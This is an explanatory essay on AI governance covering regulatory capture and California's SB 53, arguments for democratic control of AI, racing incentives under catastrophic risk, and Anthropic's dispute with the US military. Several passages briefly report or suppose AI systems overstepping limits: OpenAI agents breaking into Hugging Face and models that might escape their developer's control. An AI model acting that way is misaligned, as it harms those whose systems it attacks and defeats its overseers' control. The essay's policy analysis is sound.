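Regulatory capture is the shift of regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. Capture is easier to allege than to prove. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), a collection edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, Carpenter suggests that anyone alleging capture should explain what the public interest required, and show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest and that the industry intended and worked for that result.

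Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts for a 2024 study of how companies influence AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which is steering which issues officials discuss, and 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying. The experts worried most about weak rules, no rules, or rules that emphasised some goals at the expense of others. These are informed opinions about how regulatory capture might happen, not measurements of how often it does.

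The changes to SB 53 in 2025 come closest to meeting Carpenter's test. The public had an interest in the state learning about serious losses of control, the legislature narrowed the duty to report them, and industry groups had lobbied for a weaker bill. The Hugging Face break-in then showed what the narrower wording left out. The July version might have brought the state too many reports of trivial damage, but legislators could have addressed that concern by setting a minimum loss instead of excluding property damage altogether.

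The charge of capture fits SB 53 as a whole less well. A captured legislature is unlikely to have passed a law that most of the industry's trade groups resisted, or to have halved the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe. California seems to have made concessions on particular duties while keeping its basic aim.

Critics accuse Anthropic of a different kind of capture. James Andrew Lewis, a researcher and former diplomat, told Earle that a company can benefit from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". Some members of Congress suspect that Anthropic's talk of safety hides a wish to hinder its competitors.

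SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, gives this theory little support. Its heaviest duties don't apply to a startup until it is already large. Complying is easier for Anthropic than for a large rival with no safety framework, because Anthropic had published one years earlier. But the same would be true of any rule that requires what a careful company already does.

The suspicion is more plausible for other policies. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* lists export controls on chips and "distillation", the practice of training one model on another's answers. Anthropic has publicly called for tighter controls on both, mainly out of concern about China. These controls might make the world safer, but they would also slow some companies that sell cheaper alternatives to Claude. A company's commercial interest in a policy is a good reason for officials to get evidence from someone else, though it doesn't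 make the company's argument wrong.

The Senate draft could create a stronger barrier to competition than SB 53 does, because a developer would risk losing permission to release its model. Senators were still arguing in September about who should run the safety tests. If the largest developers supplied the tests and the experts, they could set the conditions for their rivals to enter the market. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. That would reduce the risk if the government could hire enough experts who do not depend on the industry for their next job.

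## What is democratic control of AI, and are people entitled to it?

Democratic control of AI means that the people subject to decisions about AI can make, direct or overturn those decisions as equals. No law gives the public a right to vote on a new model, so whether people are entitled to democratic control is mainly a moral question. People have a good claim to control decisions that expose them to catastrophic risk and decisions to use AI in policing and welfare, but a much weaker claim to vote on ordinary AI products.

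### Four things called "democratising AI"

AI companies often say that they are democratising AI. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, in *Democratising AI*, separate four meanings of the phrase. One of their examples is an AI tool for discovering drugs, and it shows how the meanings differ:

| What becomes more democratic | General meaning | What it could mean for the drug tool |
|---|---|---|
| Use | More people can use AI | Anyone can use the tool online |
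| Development | More people can build and modify AI | The company publishes the weights |
| Profits | More people share the money that AI earns | The company pays a special tax or donates part of its profits |
| Governance | More people influence decisions about AI | The public or its representatives decide who may use the tool |

Suppose a company develops an AI model that few people besides pharmaceutical researchers would gain much from, but that anyone could repurpose to look for new poisons. If voters therefore restrict it to licensed laboratories, its governance becomes more democratic, but its use and development become less so. If the company publishes the weights anyway, it widens access by overriding the public's decision.

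Sharing profits doesn't give people control either. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, a developer would commit itself to donating a meaningful part of its profits if they exceeded a threshold such as 1% of the world's economic output, or more than $1 trillion a year. The donations would not give the recipients a say over what the company built.

Seger and colleagues conclude that governance takes precedence, because wider access is good only if it fits the interests and values of the people it affects. That goes slightly too far, since a cheap medical chatbot can help someone who cannot afford a doctor even if nobody voted for it. But they are right that a company should not call wide access democratic in a way that implies public approval.

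### What democratic control is not

Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues point out in *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?* that American parents in the 1950s could buy their children a toy laboratory containing uranium. Access to uranium was unusually wide, but nobody would call that democratic control of nuclear technology.

Public-interest governance aims to serve the public, whether or not the public takes part. A board of honest scientists could run an AI developer for the good of humanity without consulting anyone else, but it would have to decide what "good" meant, and people disagree about that. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* argues for contestability, which means that outsiders can challenge a company's decisions and that the company's procedures respond to them. This gives the public some influence, but the public does not have control if the company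 always makes the final decision.

Government control can also be undemocratic. A dictatorship could own every data centre in its territory, and an elected government can make important decisions out of public view. Zimmermann's *How to really democratize AI* describes how several German states have adopted police software from the American company Palantir under bland names, such as HessenData in Hesse and VeRA in Bavaria, and citizens can hardly object to contracts they have not heard of. In a 2024 interview with the AI company Imbue, the philosopher Seth Lazar questioned whether an unelected executive in a distant country should decide how people may use AI tools. He added that having your compatriots decide is not enough unless they have the proper authority.

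The public has some democratic control over AI when an elected legislature passes a law on it and voters can replace the legislators, even if people do not vote on every decision. SB 53 and the AI Act are examples of such laws. Much of the disagreement is about whether people are entitled to more control than this.

### The argument from power

One argument for democratic control starts from the power that developers have:

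1. Some developers have great power over other people.
2. Anyone with great power over others must answer to them.
3. The market does not make developers answer to the people over whom they have power.
4. Those people are therefore entitled to some other way of holding developers to account.

Lazar (2024) supports the first premise in *Automatic Authorities*. He says that one party has power over another if it can affect that person's prospects, options, or beliefs and desires. This power matters more when it has larger effects, covers more of a person's life, or extends over more people. A chatbot's influence may therefore matter a great deal even if it barely affects any single user. In an electorate of 10 million split exactly in half, persuading one in 500 of one side's voters to switch would give the other side a majority of 20,000. Lazar also argues that a company governs its users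 when it trains a model to refuse certain requests, because it applies its own rules automatically and offers no appeal.

For the second premise, supporters can draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who calls the rule of employers over workers "private government". She means "arbitrary, unaccountable power over those it governs", as quoted in the Economic Policy Institute's *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on ‘Private Government’*. Workers must obey a manager they did not elect and cannot remove. Anderson argues that it makes little difference to them whether the manager works for a company or the state.

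One objection is that users who dislike ChatGPT's rules can switch to Claude in a few minutes, and OpenAI then loses customers. Anderson answers the same objection about workers by arguing that only a small minority can realistically quit, since most would have to go to another employer with similar powers. Her answer is much less convincing for chatbots, which are easier to replace than jobs.

The argument is more convincing when applied to people who never chose the AI system. A job applicant cannot decide which model an employer uses to sort applications. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) draws on the political theorist Iris Marion Young's view that people are dominated when others set the conditions of their actions and they have no say in return. The paper applies this view to search engines and social media, which many people can hardly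 avoid. Frontier models could become as hard to avoid if most employers, schools and public offices built their services on two or three of them.

Even so, those in power can answer to people without giving them a vote. Anderson's own remedies include making it easier to quit, the rule of law and basic rights at work, as well as a voice for workers. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that private companies' automated decisions also need to be made legitimate, but that the right method depends on the kind of power and each method's drawbacks. A rejected job applicant may need an explanation and an appeal more than a seat on the developer's board. Lazar adds in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to find out whether those in power are using it legitimately. The argument from power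 therefore strongly supports disclosure, appeals and general laws, but supports direct public control only where those fail.

### The argument from affected interests

Another argument applies even to a developer that has no power to give anyone orders:

1. People should share in decisions that affect their interests.
2. Decisions about frontier models affect nearly everyone's interests.
3. Nearly everyone should therefore share in those decisions.

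In *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Erman and Furendal (2025) similarly write that AI should arguably be under democratic control because it affects everyone.

The political theorist Robert Goodin gave the first premise its best-known modern defence in 2007. He argued that nobody can tell whom a decision will affect until someone has made it, so a fair procedure has to include everyone whom any of the possible decisions might affect. He recognised that this would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. If OpenAI raised its prices, for example, students in Nairobi and competitors in Paris would both have a claim to vote on the increase. The philosopher Robert Nozick had already attacked the principle with the case of a woman who receives four marriage proposals. Her choice greatly affects all four men, but none of them is entitled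 to a vote on it.

Defenders can reply that people's influence should be proportional to their stake. A student who pays slightly more for a chatbot would then get almost no say, while someone whose life was at risk would get a large one. This is more plausible, but somebody has to measure the stakes, and it still does not explain why the four men in Nozick's case get no vote. A narrower principle would include only people whom a decision forces to do something. That would explain why the men get no vote, but it would also exclude a bystander whom an AI-assisted attack might kill.

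People can also be given a say without a vote. Wielinga and Buijsman argue that decision-makers should listen to the people they affect, even when this does not improve the result, because doing so treats them as equals. They cite a 2019 experiment in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods among their members. Explaining the algorithm's rules did not make people think it fairer, but letting them discuss and change the division did, even though 80% of the groups left it as it was. This suggests that people value having a say for its own sake, but as Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge, the participants may have discovered that the algorithm's division was already the best one. Even if having a say does make people feel more fairly treated, that does not show they have a right to take part.

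If a decision affects someone, the decision-maker has good reason to consider that person's interests, and often to consult them. But people are affected by others' decisions too often for this alone to give them a right to vote on those decisions.

### The argument from risk

The argument from risk picks out a much smaller set of decisions:

1. Nobody may expose other people to a serious risk of death without authorisation from them.
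2. Training or releasing some frontier models could expose many people to such a risk.
3. A developer cannot ask each of those people individually.
4. It therefore needs authorisation from a procedure that counts them all as equals.

Suppose a developer believes there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that its next model will help someone start an epidemic that kills a million people. On average, the model would cause 100 deaths this way. The developer also expects it to save 300 lives by speeding up medical research, and to earn $5 billion. The directors decide to go ahead. Their arithmetic may be right, but they have risked the lives of people who did not agree to it, and the company keeps most of the profit.

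Defenders of the company can answer that airlines, chemical plants and lorry drivers also expose strangers to some risk of death. If each of them needed special permission from everyone nearby, the economy would stop. They operate under general law instead, as AI developers do.

The reply is that the public authorises those risks through general law. Elected legislators decide how fast lorries may go and who may drive them, inspectors can shut a dangerous plant, and victims can sue. Developers can cite SB 53 and the AI Act as laws of this kind. But SB 53 lets a company write its own safety framework, so California would not have judged whether a 1 in 10,000 chance was acceptable. The AI Act comes closer to public authorisation because the AI Office can reject a framework as inadequate.

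Lawsuits also do less to control the largest risks. If a court valued each death at $10 million, the damages for an epidemic that killed a million people would be $10 trillion, far more than any developer could pay. An epidemic could also kill people in Kenya. Kenyans can't vote in California or the EU, so they could reasonably object that they had no say in either law.

The second premise is disputable, since nobody can measure these probabilities well. If the true chance of the epidemic were one in a billion, the developer would impose less risk than many ordinary businesses do. But that uncertainty is a poor reason to let the company that profits from the model choose the estimate alone. Seger and colleagues compare developers with BP, whose cost-cutting contributed to the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, and warn that competition could push AI companies into similarly rash decisions.

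This is the best of the three arguments. It supports a legally binding limit on risk, set by people who answer to voters, but does not require a referendum on every model.

### Himmelreich's case against democratising AI

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the demand that more people should take part in more decisions about AI. He makes five objections.

Himmelreich argues first that the demand for democratic control of AI has weak foundations. Institutions need democratic legitimation when they coerce people, have a pervasive impact on their lives or organise social cooperation. A state does all of these, but Himmelreich thinks AI does none of them by itself. An algorithm that flags welfare fraud has power over claimants only because a public agency uses it, so the public should control the agency. Wielinga and Buijsman answer that search engines and social networks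 could not exist without their algorithms, so separating the technology from the institution is artificial. They also report that civil servants in Dutch cities have introduced algorithmic systems without a policy decision by elected politicians. This shows that existing control has gaps, but it also partly supports Himmelreich, because the natural remedy is for politicians to supervise their civil servants.

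He also considers participation redundant, since countries already have legislatures, courts and regulators. The AI Act and SB 53 have strengthened this objection since 2022. But SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, so a country can have the right institutions and still leave important decisions to a company.

Another objection is that participation takes resources and so creates injustice, because the most marginalised people lack "the time, the money, the relevant social capital" to take part, in words quoted by Wielinga and Buijsman. Meetings about AI would attract people with free time and strong opinions. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants, which would help with a few important decisions a year but not with thousands.

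Himmelreich's remaining objections are that participation has moral blind spots of its own and that it is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt it. For example, a panel of chatbot users might vote for lower prices without thinking about the workers who label the training data. And if a hiring system discriminates against a minority, its victims need a court to enforce discrimination law, because they might be outnumbered in a vote.

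He would let democratic institutions set general standards and leave the details, such as which data to train on, to developers and experts. This division of labour is sensible, but the details can settle the question the standard was meant to decide. For example, a legislature may prohibit models that pose an unreasonable risk of helping terrorists. If the developer's engineers then choose which test score counts as an unreasonable risk, they have decided how much risk the public will bear.

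Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, identify eight common sceptical arguments that they consider misconceptions, though they grant that democratisation may have drawbacks. Himmelreich is less opposed to democratic control than his title suggests, since he wants to make the administrative and executive bodies that already make collective decisions more democratic. His objections are strong against regular public involvement in product design but barely apply to a legislature that limits catastrophic risk.

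### Masley's defence of unpopular products

The blogger Andy Masley worries that people use the word "democracy" to suppress things they dislike. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, he contrasts two ideals. In a pluralist democracy, people with very different values control their government without forcing one another into a single way of life. In a homogenising democracy, the majority's values govern everything.

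Masley imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, where residents vote on every new building. The Muslims want to buy land for a mosque but would probably lose the vote. He also imagines a product that a quarter of people like, half hate and a quarter don't care about. He argues that it would be wrong to ban the product merely because more people hate it than like it. Most new products reach the market without a vote, and he sees no reason to treat a chatbot differently just because it is unpopular.

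This is a good argument against banning chatbots out of dislike, but it is less persuasive about data centres, which he also discusses. The mosque example depends on freedom of religion, which many constitutions protect from majorities. Nobody has a comparable right to build a data centre, and elected councils often decide where factories and roads may go. The voters who rejected data centres in the November ballot measures did not stop anyone from using a chatbot. If every town did the same, however, local votes could together come close to a ban.

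Masley also rejects the idea that chatbots should reflect majority opinion. He notes that more Americans have a positive view of Jefferson Davis, the president of the slave-holding Confederacy, than a negative one, and he is glad that the leading chatbots disagree with them. Others take the idea more seriously. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats AI systems as social choice functions, which combine many people's preferences into a single result, and asks how the public could share in decisions throughout their development. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) compares letting the people affected choose an AI system's values with leaving the choice to ethics experts. Masley prefers a third course, in which different communities have their own models.

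His solution works as long as people can choose among good models with different values. He accepts that this might change, and says he would reconsider whose opinions should count if AI came to determine nearly everything on Earth. He also makes exceptions for concentrated corporate power and for extreme risks. He largely agrees with the people he is criticising about catastrophic risk, and thinks people should have democratic control over whether their neighbours can get nuclear weapons. He also thinks people can reasonably demand interventions in AI that he would not normally consider for other technologies.

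### Which AI decisions are different?

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) argues that democratic governance is particularly valuable for decisions with systemic effects on society. The arguments above suggest that the public has a stronger claim to decide when people cannot avoid the effects, when nobody could undo or pay for the harm, and when the decision involves the powers of the state.

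| Decision | Can people avoid the effects? | Who has the best claim to decide? |
|---|---|---|
| How friendly a chatbot should sound | Usually, by switching | The company, within consumer law |
| Whether to build a data centre in a town | Only by moving away | Local voters or their representatives, within general law |
| Whether the police should use an AI system to identify suspects | No | Elected politicians, with a right of appeal for suspects |
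| Whether to publish weights that could help someone make a biological weapon | No, and nobody can recall the copies | A regulator, within limits set by a legislature |
| Whether to train a model that might escape its developer's control | No | A regulator, within limits that several countries have ideally agreed |

Governments restrict medicines and license nuclear power stations for similar reasons, but neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires a developer to get a licence before training a frontier model. Zimmermann argues that the public should be able to shape AI well before companies finish building it. She is clearly right about the last decision in the table, because a model could escape before its developer releases anything for the public to judge.

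### What people say they want

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults in August 2024, 58% were more concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% were more concerned that it would go too far. But 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The survey also found that 55% wanted more control over how AI was used in their own lives.

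The University of Melbourne and KPMG, an accounting firm, surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Seventy percent thought AI regulation was necessary. About three-quarters expected international laws, and slightly fewer expected regulation by their national government.

In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict controls on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI. It reported that a combined 64% thought either that nobody should develop such systems until they are proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop them.

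These surveys show broad support for more regulation, in America and elsewhere. They show much less clearly whom people want in charge, since many Americans who want stricter rules must also doubt that their government can enforce them. People can also worry about AI and still want to use it. Masley cites polls in which about a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots daily, while Americans overall expect AI to make society worse.

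Even a clear majority in a poll does not authorise anyone to act. The pollster chooses the question, and respondents answer it quickly without having to accept the trade-offs. A person who wants AI to be "proven safe" has not said what would count as proof, or how many years of medical progress she would give up while waiting for it. Most of the public is never asked. In an election or a referendum, every eligible voter can take part under rules published in advance, the result has legal force, and a later vote can reverse it. A company's consultation has the same weakness as a poll if the company is free to ignore the answer.

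People do not lose an entitlement because of a poll result either. Even if most people told Pew they would rather leave AI to the companies, each of them would still have a claim not to be exposed to a serious risk of death without authorisation.

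## Would democratic control lead to better decisions?

Democratic control would probably improve decisions that could badly hurt outsiders. Developers keep most of the profit from a risky release and bear little of the harm, and a developer that delays a release to be careful can lose business to competitors. The case is weaker for other decisions, because voters and governments also make mistakes. Developers' record of breaking rules supports democratic control less than it seems to, because elected legislatures wrote many of those rules.

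### Private profits and shared harm

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Suppose releasing a model would earn a developer $2 billion and cause an average of $5 billion in harm to other people, and the developer expects to pay them $500 million in damages. The developer would gain $1.5 billion from the release, and the people harmed would lose $4.5 billion.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that developers make decisions about release and scaling without paying for the catastrophic risks they create. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

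One objection is that developers already have reason to avoid the worst catastrophes, which would kill them too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which everyone shares the danger, and finds that raising the risk does not stop the race. To see how this can happen, suppose the winner of a race between two equal developers gets $100 billion, the loser gets $20 billion, and both get nothing if there is a catastrophe. A developer that drops out gets the loser's share without making a catastrophe any less likely, so it can expect to earn more by staying in.

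| Chance of catastrophe | Average value of racing | Average value of dropping out |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $54 billion | $18 billion |
| 50% | $30 billion | $10 billion |

Racing is worth three times as much as dropping out in both rows, because the risk reduces both payoffs by the same proportion. This result assumes that dropping out makes nobody safer. If one company's restraint greatly reduced the danger, dropping out could be worth the lost profit.

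An externality justifies some public action, but that action could be a tax or stricter liability, with no public say over individual models. Those remedies work badly when the damage could exceed everything the company owns. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares AI development with drug development, where companies compete intensely but seldom race to the bottom on safety because they need approval before selling a drug, face huge liability and have customers who prefer proven medicines. Regulators created by elected legislatures, rather than voters themselves, approve each drug.

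Regulators have skewed incentives too. An official who approves a harmful medical product gets blamed, but few people notice the patients who would have benefited from one the official delayed.

### What competition does to caution

In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety framework the commitment to pause development if it could not keep risks acceptably low. Anthropic (2026) explained that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible without collective action. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, report that the company also argued that less responsible developers could take the lead if it slowed down alone. They accept that the problem is real, and conclude that Anthropic's own reasoning implies it should push harder for regulation. They also point out that the old commitment had an escape clause, so it was never as firm as many people thought.

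Anthropic has an obvious interest in this explanation, so evidence from people with no company to defend is useful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who raced in pairs. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

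The researchers had predicted that players facing a 90% maximum would be more careful than those facing 60%. They found no significant difference, and the players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. In a later, exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so. Players also seemed more likely to choose unsafe development when they were falling behind, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

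In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who took the risk, so the results are evidence about racing but not about externalities. Volunteers in a short game are also a poor substitute for a company's directors. But the main pattern fits Anthropic's account and suggests that a rule binding every developer would do more than asking each one to be careful.

### Can a varied group outperform experts?

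Even a public body with better incentives might choose badly if it understood less than the developers. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, argues in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters* (2012) that including more people tends to improve decisions because it brings in more ways of seeing a problem. She illustrates this with the film *Twelve Angry Men*. Nearly all the jurors begin by thinking the defendant guilty, but one man's doubts start a discussion in which different jurors notice different flaws in the evidence, and they acquit.

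She relies heavily on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, often summarised as "diversity trumps ability". The following example is adapted from *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023). There are four possible safety rules, A, B, C and D, each better than the one before. An engineer can improve A into B and C into D, but sees nothing wrong with B. A nurse can improve B into C, but has no ideas about A or C. When each works alone, the engineer does better on average than the nurse. But two identical engineers who start with A get stuck at B, while the engineer and the nurse together reach D.

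The theorem generalises this, but only under the strong assumptions that everyone agrees which answers are better, nobody ever makes an answer worse, and someone in the pool can improve any answer except the best. In this model, adding copies of the best problem solver achieves nothing. Romaniega argues that the theorem's conclusion nearly restates its assumptions. In a real committee, a confident member can talk the others out of C and back to B. Members may also disagree about whether C is better, for instance if it saves lives but delays a useful medicine.

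Hong and Page also ran a computer simulation, which Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). In the simulation, 2,000 possible answers are arranged in a loop, each with a random score from 1 to 100. Each problem solver can make jumps of three fixed lengths and moves whenever a jump leads to a higher score. Nine solvers picked at random reached an average score of 94.8, compared with 92.5 for the nine who scored best individually.

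Because the scores were random, though, a solver who did well on one problem had no advantage on the next. Grim and colleagues say the "best" solvers were lucky rather than expert. When they gave neighbouring answers similar scores, skill carried over between problems, and beyond a certain point the best performers narrowly beat the varied groups. The varied groups did better again when the solvers could draw on a wider range of jumps.

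In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, Thompson called Hong and Page's arguments fundamentally flawed. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* dismisses her mathematical criticisms as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant. Grim and colleagues' results suggest that diversity can beat ability, but not reliably enough to show that a public assembly would outperform a panel of experts.

For AI, how much weight expertise deserves depends on the question. Virologists can use what they know about one pathogen to judge whether a model could help someone build another, so their expertise should count for a lot. Nobody has comparable experience of how schools, courts and families will react to a new kind of model, so a mixed group could well notice something the developer missed. A company could appoint such a group without democratic control, but Landemore argues that it is safest to include everyone because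 nobody can predict which perspectives a society will need. This is a good reason to choose members widely, but a weaker reason to follow the majority on technical questions.

### Do voters know enough about AI?

The philosopher Jason Brennan argued in his 2016 book *Against Democracy* that most voters are badly informed and that citizens have a right to competent government. He favours experimenting with epistocracy, which gives knowledgeable people more political power, for example through extra votes for anyone who passes a test.

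Voters' ignorance alone doesn't necessarily lead to bad decisions. If 900 voters guess at random between two answers and 100 know the right one, about 550 will vote for it. The economist Bryan Caplan objected in 2007 that voters' mistakes lean in the same direction. If 60% of the 900 share a wrong belief and vote accordingly, the right answer gets only 460 votes. Caplan adds that a single vote almost never decides an election, so voters lose little by keeping a comfortable false belief.

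Landemore concedes that majority rule amplifies shared mistakes, but she thinks severe cases are unlikely in a society that encourages dissent, provided voters know at least a little. That may be too optimistic in the case of AI. Masley says that many stories about data centres, such as those about taps running dry, mostly do not hold up when checked and spread because people want them to be true. If he is right, belief in these stories is the kind of shared error that worries Caplan.

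A better reply is that voters rarely have to settle technical questions themselves. They can decide how much risk to accept in exchange for faster medical progress, and elect people who hire experts to work out the details. Ordinary people can also learn. Porter's *Policy by the People* describes how 185 French citizens chosen by lot studied end-of-life care with help from experts and produced detailed proposals. But politicians kept the final say, so the case is better evidence that citizens can advise than that they can govern.

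AI might make learning easier. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) discusses using a model as an "expert on tap" that answers participants' questions. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) supports the general idea but notes that such tools, though they have worked in carefully designed settings, are not yet reliable across real deployments. Participants would also have reason to distrust a chatbot's advice on whether to regulate the company that made it.

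Epistocracy is especially unsuited to AI policy. Many of the people who would score highest on a test about frontier models work for developers or own shares in them, so giving them extra votes would increase the influence of those who profit from the risk.

### Slow governments, captured regulators and foreign rivals

Anthropic complains that governments have acted slowly on AI safety while models improved rapidly, but the company also takes a long time to gather its own evidence. It supported a long laboratory trial to test whether its models increased biological risks, and says that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A private company would therefore face some of the same delay as a legislature.

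A legislature can reduce the delay by setting a general standard and letting a regulator apply it, as the AI Act does. Slowness can also be an advantage. Landemore and Tasioulas wrote *We need to democratize AI* in response to events at OpenAI in 2023, when the board fired Sam Altman and he was reinstated within days. They call state regulation sluggish but warn that people with concentrated power can make bad decisions quickly.

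Regulatory capture is also a risk, since lobbyists have more reason to influence a regulator that can block a model than one that can only ask questions. But leaving the decision to the developer does not reduce the industry's influence over it.

The last common worry is that rivals abroad will not wait. A country can apply its rules to foreign companies that want to sell there, as the EU does, but not to a foreign government that trains a model in secret. Reducing some of that danger would require an international agreement. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, a rival's choice to develop safely made players more likely to switch to doing the same. The players could see each other's choices, but governments would need a reliable way to check what happens inside foreign data centres. If the danger is that a developer loses control of its model, building the model before a rival does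 offers little protection.

### Could governments abuse the power?

Ordinary people have some leverage over those in power because states and companies need their work. Masley fears that AI could reduce this dependence and give the powerful less reason to respect voters. This is a reason to worry about a few companies controlling advanced AI, but it applies equally to governments, which also have police and armies. Governments want AI for their own purposes too, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows.

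Much of the danger comes from confusing the power to stop an unsafe model with the power to use the model or choose its political opinions. A regulator with the first power does not need the second, just as a nuclear inspector can shut down a power station without deciding who gets the electricity.

Even a power to block can be misused. An official could threaten to delay a release until the developer made its chatbot more favorable to the president. Masley also warns that people can use claims about harm to others to attack products they simply dislike. A law could limit both abuses if it allowed officials to block a model only for specific, severe risks, required them to publish their reasons, and let the developer appeal to a court. These limits depend on courts that can rule against the government, so the argument for public control is much weaker where judges lack independence.

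### Does rule-breaking show that AI needs democratic control?

People often argue that the public needs more control over AI because developers break rules. This argument also assumes, at a minimum, that the public lacked control over those rules, which is often false.

| Case | Who wrote the rule? | What might have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic downloaded pirated books, and a judge rejected its fair-use defence for keeping them in a library | Congress | Earlier enforcement |
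| Clearview has no known payments of its European fines | The EU's Parliament and member states | A way to collect fines abroad |
| A watchdog accuses OpenAI of departing from its safety framework, which OpenAI denies | OpenAI, under California's SB 53 | A framework that a public body had approved |
| OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in under SB 53 | California's legislature | A wider duty to report |

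In the first two cases, elected politicians had already made the rules. Another public vote on copyright would not have stopped the downloads, and a citizens' assembly could not make Clearview pay. When companies ignore existing rules, governments need stronger enforcement before they need another vote on the rules.

The other two cases give more support to new forms of control, but nobody has proved that OpenAI broke SB 53 in either of them. They show how much the law leaves to the company. The argument is therefore better if it starts from those gaps:

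1. Legislatures have left developers to make some decisions that could expose outsiders to severe harm, such as how much risk to accept before a release.
2. Profit and competition push developers to accept more risk than outsiders would want.
3. Developers' own promises do not reliably correct this, since they can word them vaguely or withdraw them.
4. Enforcement cannot help where there is no adequate rule to enforce.
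5. A public body could make these decisions better.
6. Legislatures should therefore transfer these particular decisions to a public body.

This version of the argument no longer depends on whether developers habitually break the law. A company that had obeyed every law could still be choosing how much danger strangers should face. The argument's weakest premise is the fifth, because a poorly staffed or captured regulator might choose worse than a careful company. The argument also supports democratic control over only a few decisions.

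Enforcement also depends partly on democratic control, because elected politicians decide how large SB 53's penalties are and how many staff the AI Office can afford. Voters who want existing rules enforced may first have to win political support for larger penalties and more staff.

### Is there time to deliberate?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the pace more than the technology will. AI may discover drugs faster, for example, while clinical trials still take years. They want institutions to reform so that people get the benefits sooner, perhaps by finding safe ways to test drugs more quickly. They think slowing change can provide useful time, but that preserving the status quo for its own sake blocks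 progress, and they cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whom Prospect counts among the "AI prophets", expects much faster progress. In *AI 2027*, a scenario he published with colleagues in 2025, AI systems take over AI research and far surpass people within about a year. Narayanan and Kapoor compare their view with this scenario in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) and explain why a middle ground is hard to find. Anthropic's framework also allows for rapid acceleration. One of its thresholds is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

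Suppose a government starts an 18-month public deliberation on whether developers may train models that can do most AI research. The public would have its answer three and a half years before such models arrive if they are five years away, but six months after they arrive if they are one year away.

Slow deliberation is therefore more useful if Kapoor and colleagues are right, at least for deciding how hospitals, schools and employers should adopt AI. Their view is less reassuring about attacks and escapes, because the institutions that slow down AI's benefits, such as hospitals that may need years to approve a new system, will not necessarily slow down these harms. OpenAI's agents did not need anyone's approval to break into Hugging Face.

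If Kokotajlo is closer to the truth, the public cannot usefully debate each model as it appears. It could still decide in advance which test results should halt training, who can order the halt and who can lift it. A regulator could then act within hours on a decision that took the public a year to make. But the public would have to choose those tests before anyone had seen the models, and grant officials strong emergency powers that they might be reluctant to give up.

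## Who should decide when a government and a developer disagree?

A legislature should set the limits on what a government may do with AI, and a developer should normally be free not to sell for uses it objects to. It is harder to say who should decide when no law covers a use, or when the government cannot easily find another supplier. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for two purposes, and the government tried to cut the company off from federal business. A court in California ruled this illegal, but an appeals court in Washington upheld a closely related measure.

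### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). These limits were only contractual. Anthropic cannot see how the military uses Claude and has no technical way to stop it.

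In autumn 2025 the Department of War wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put similar language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and weapons.
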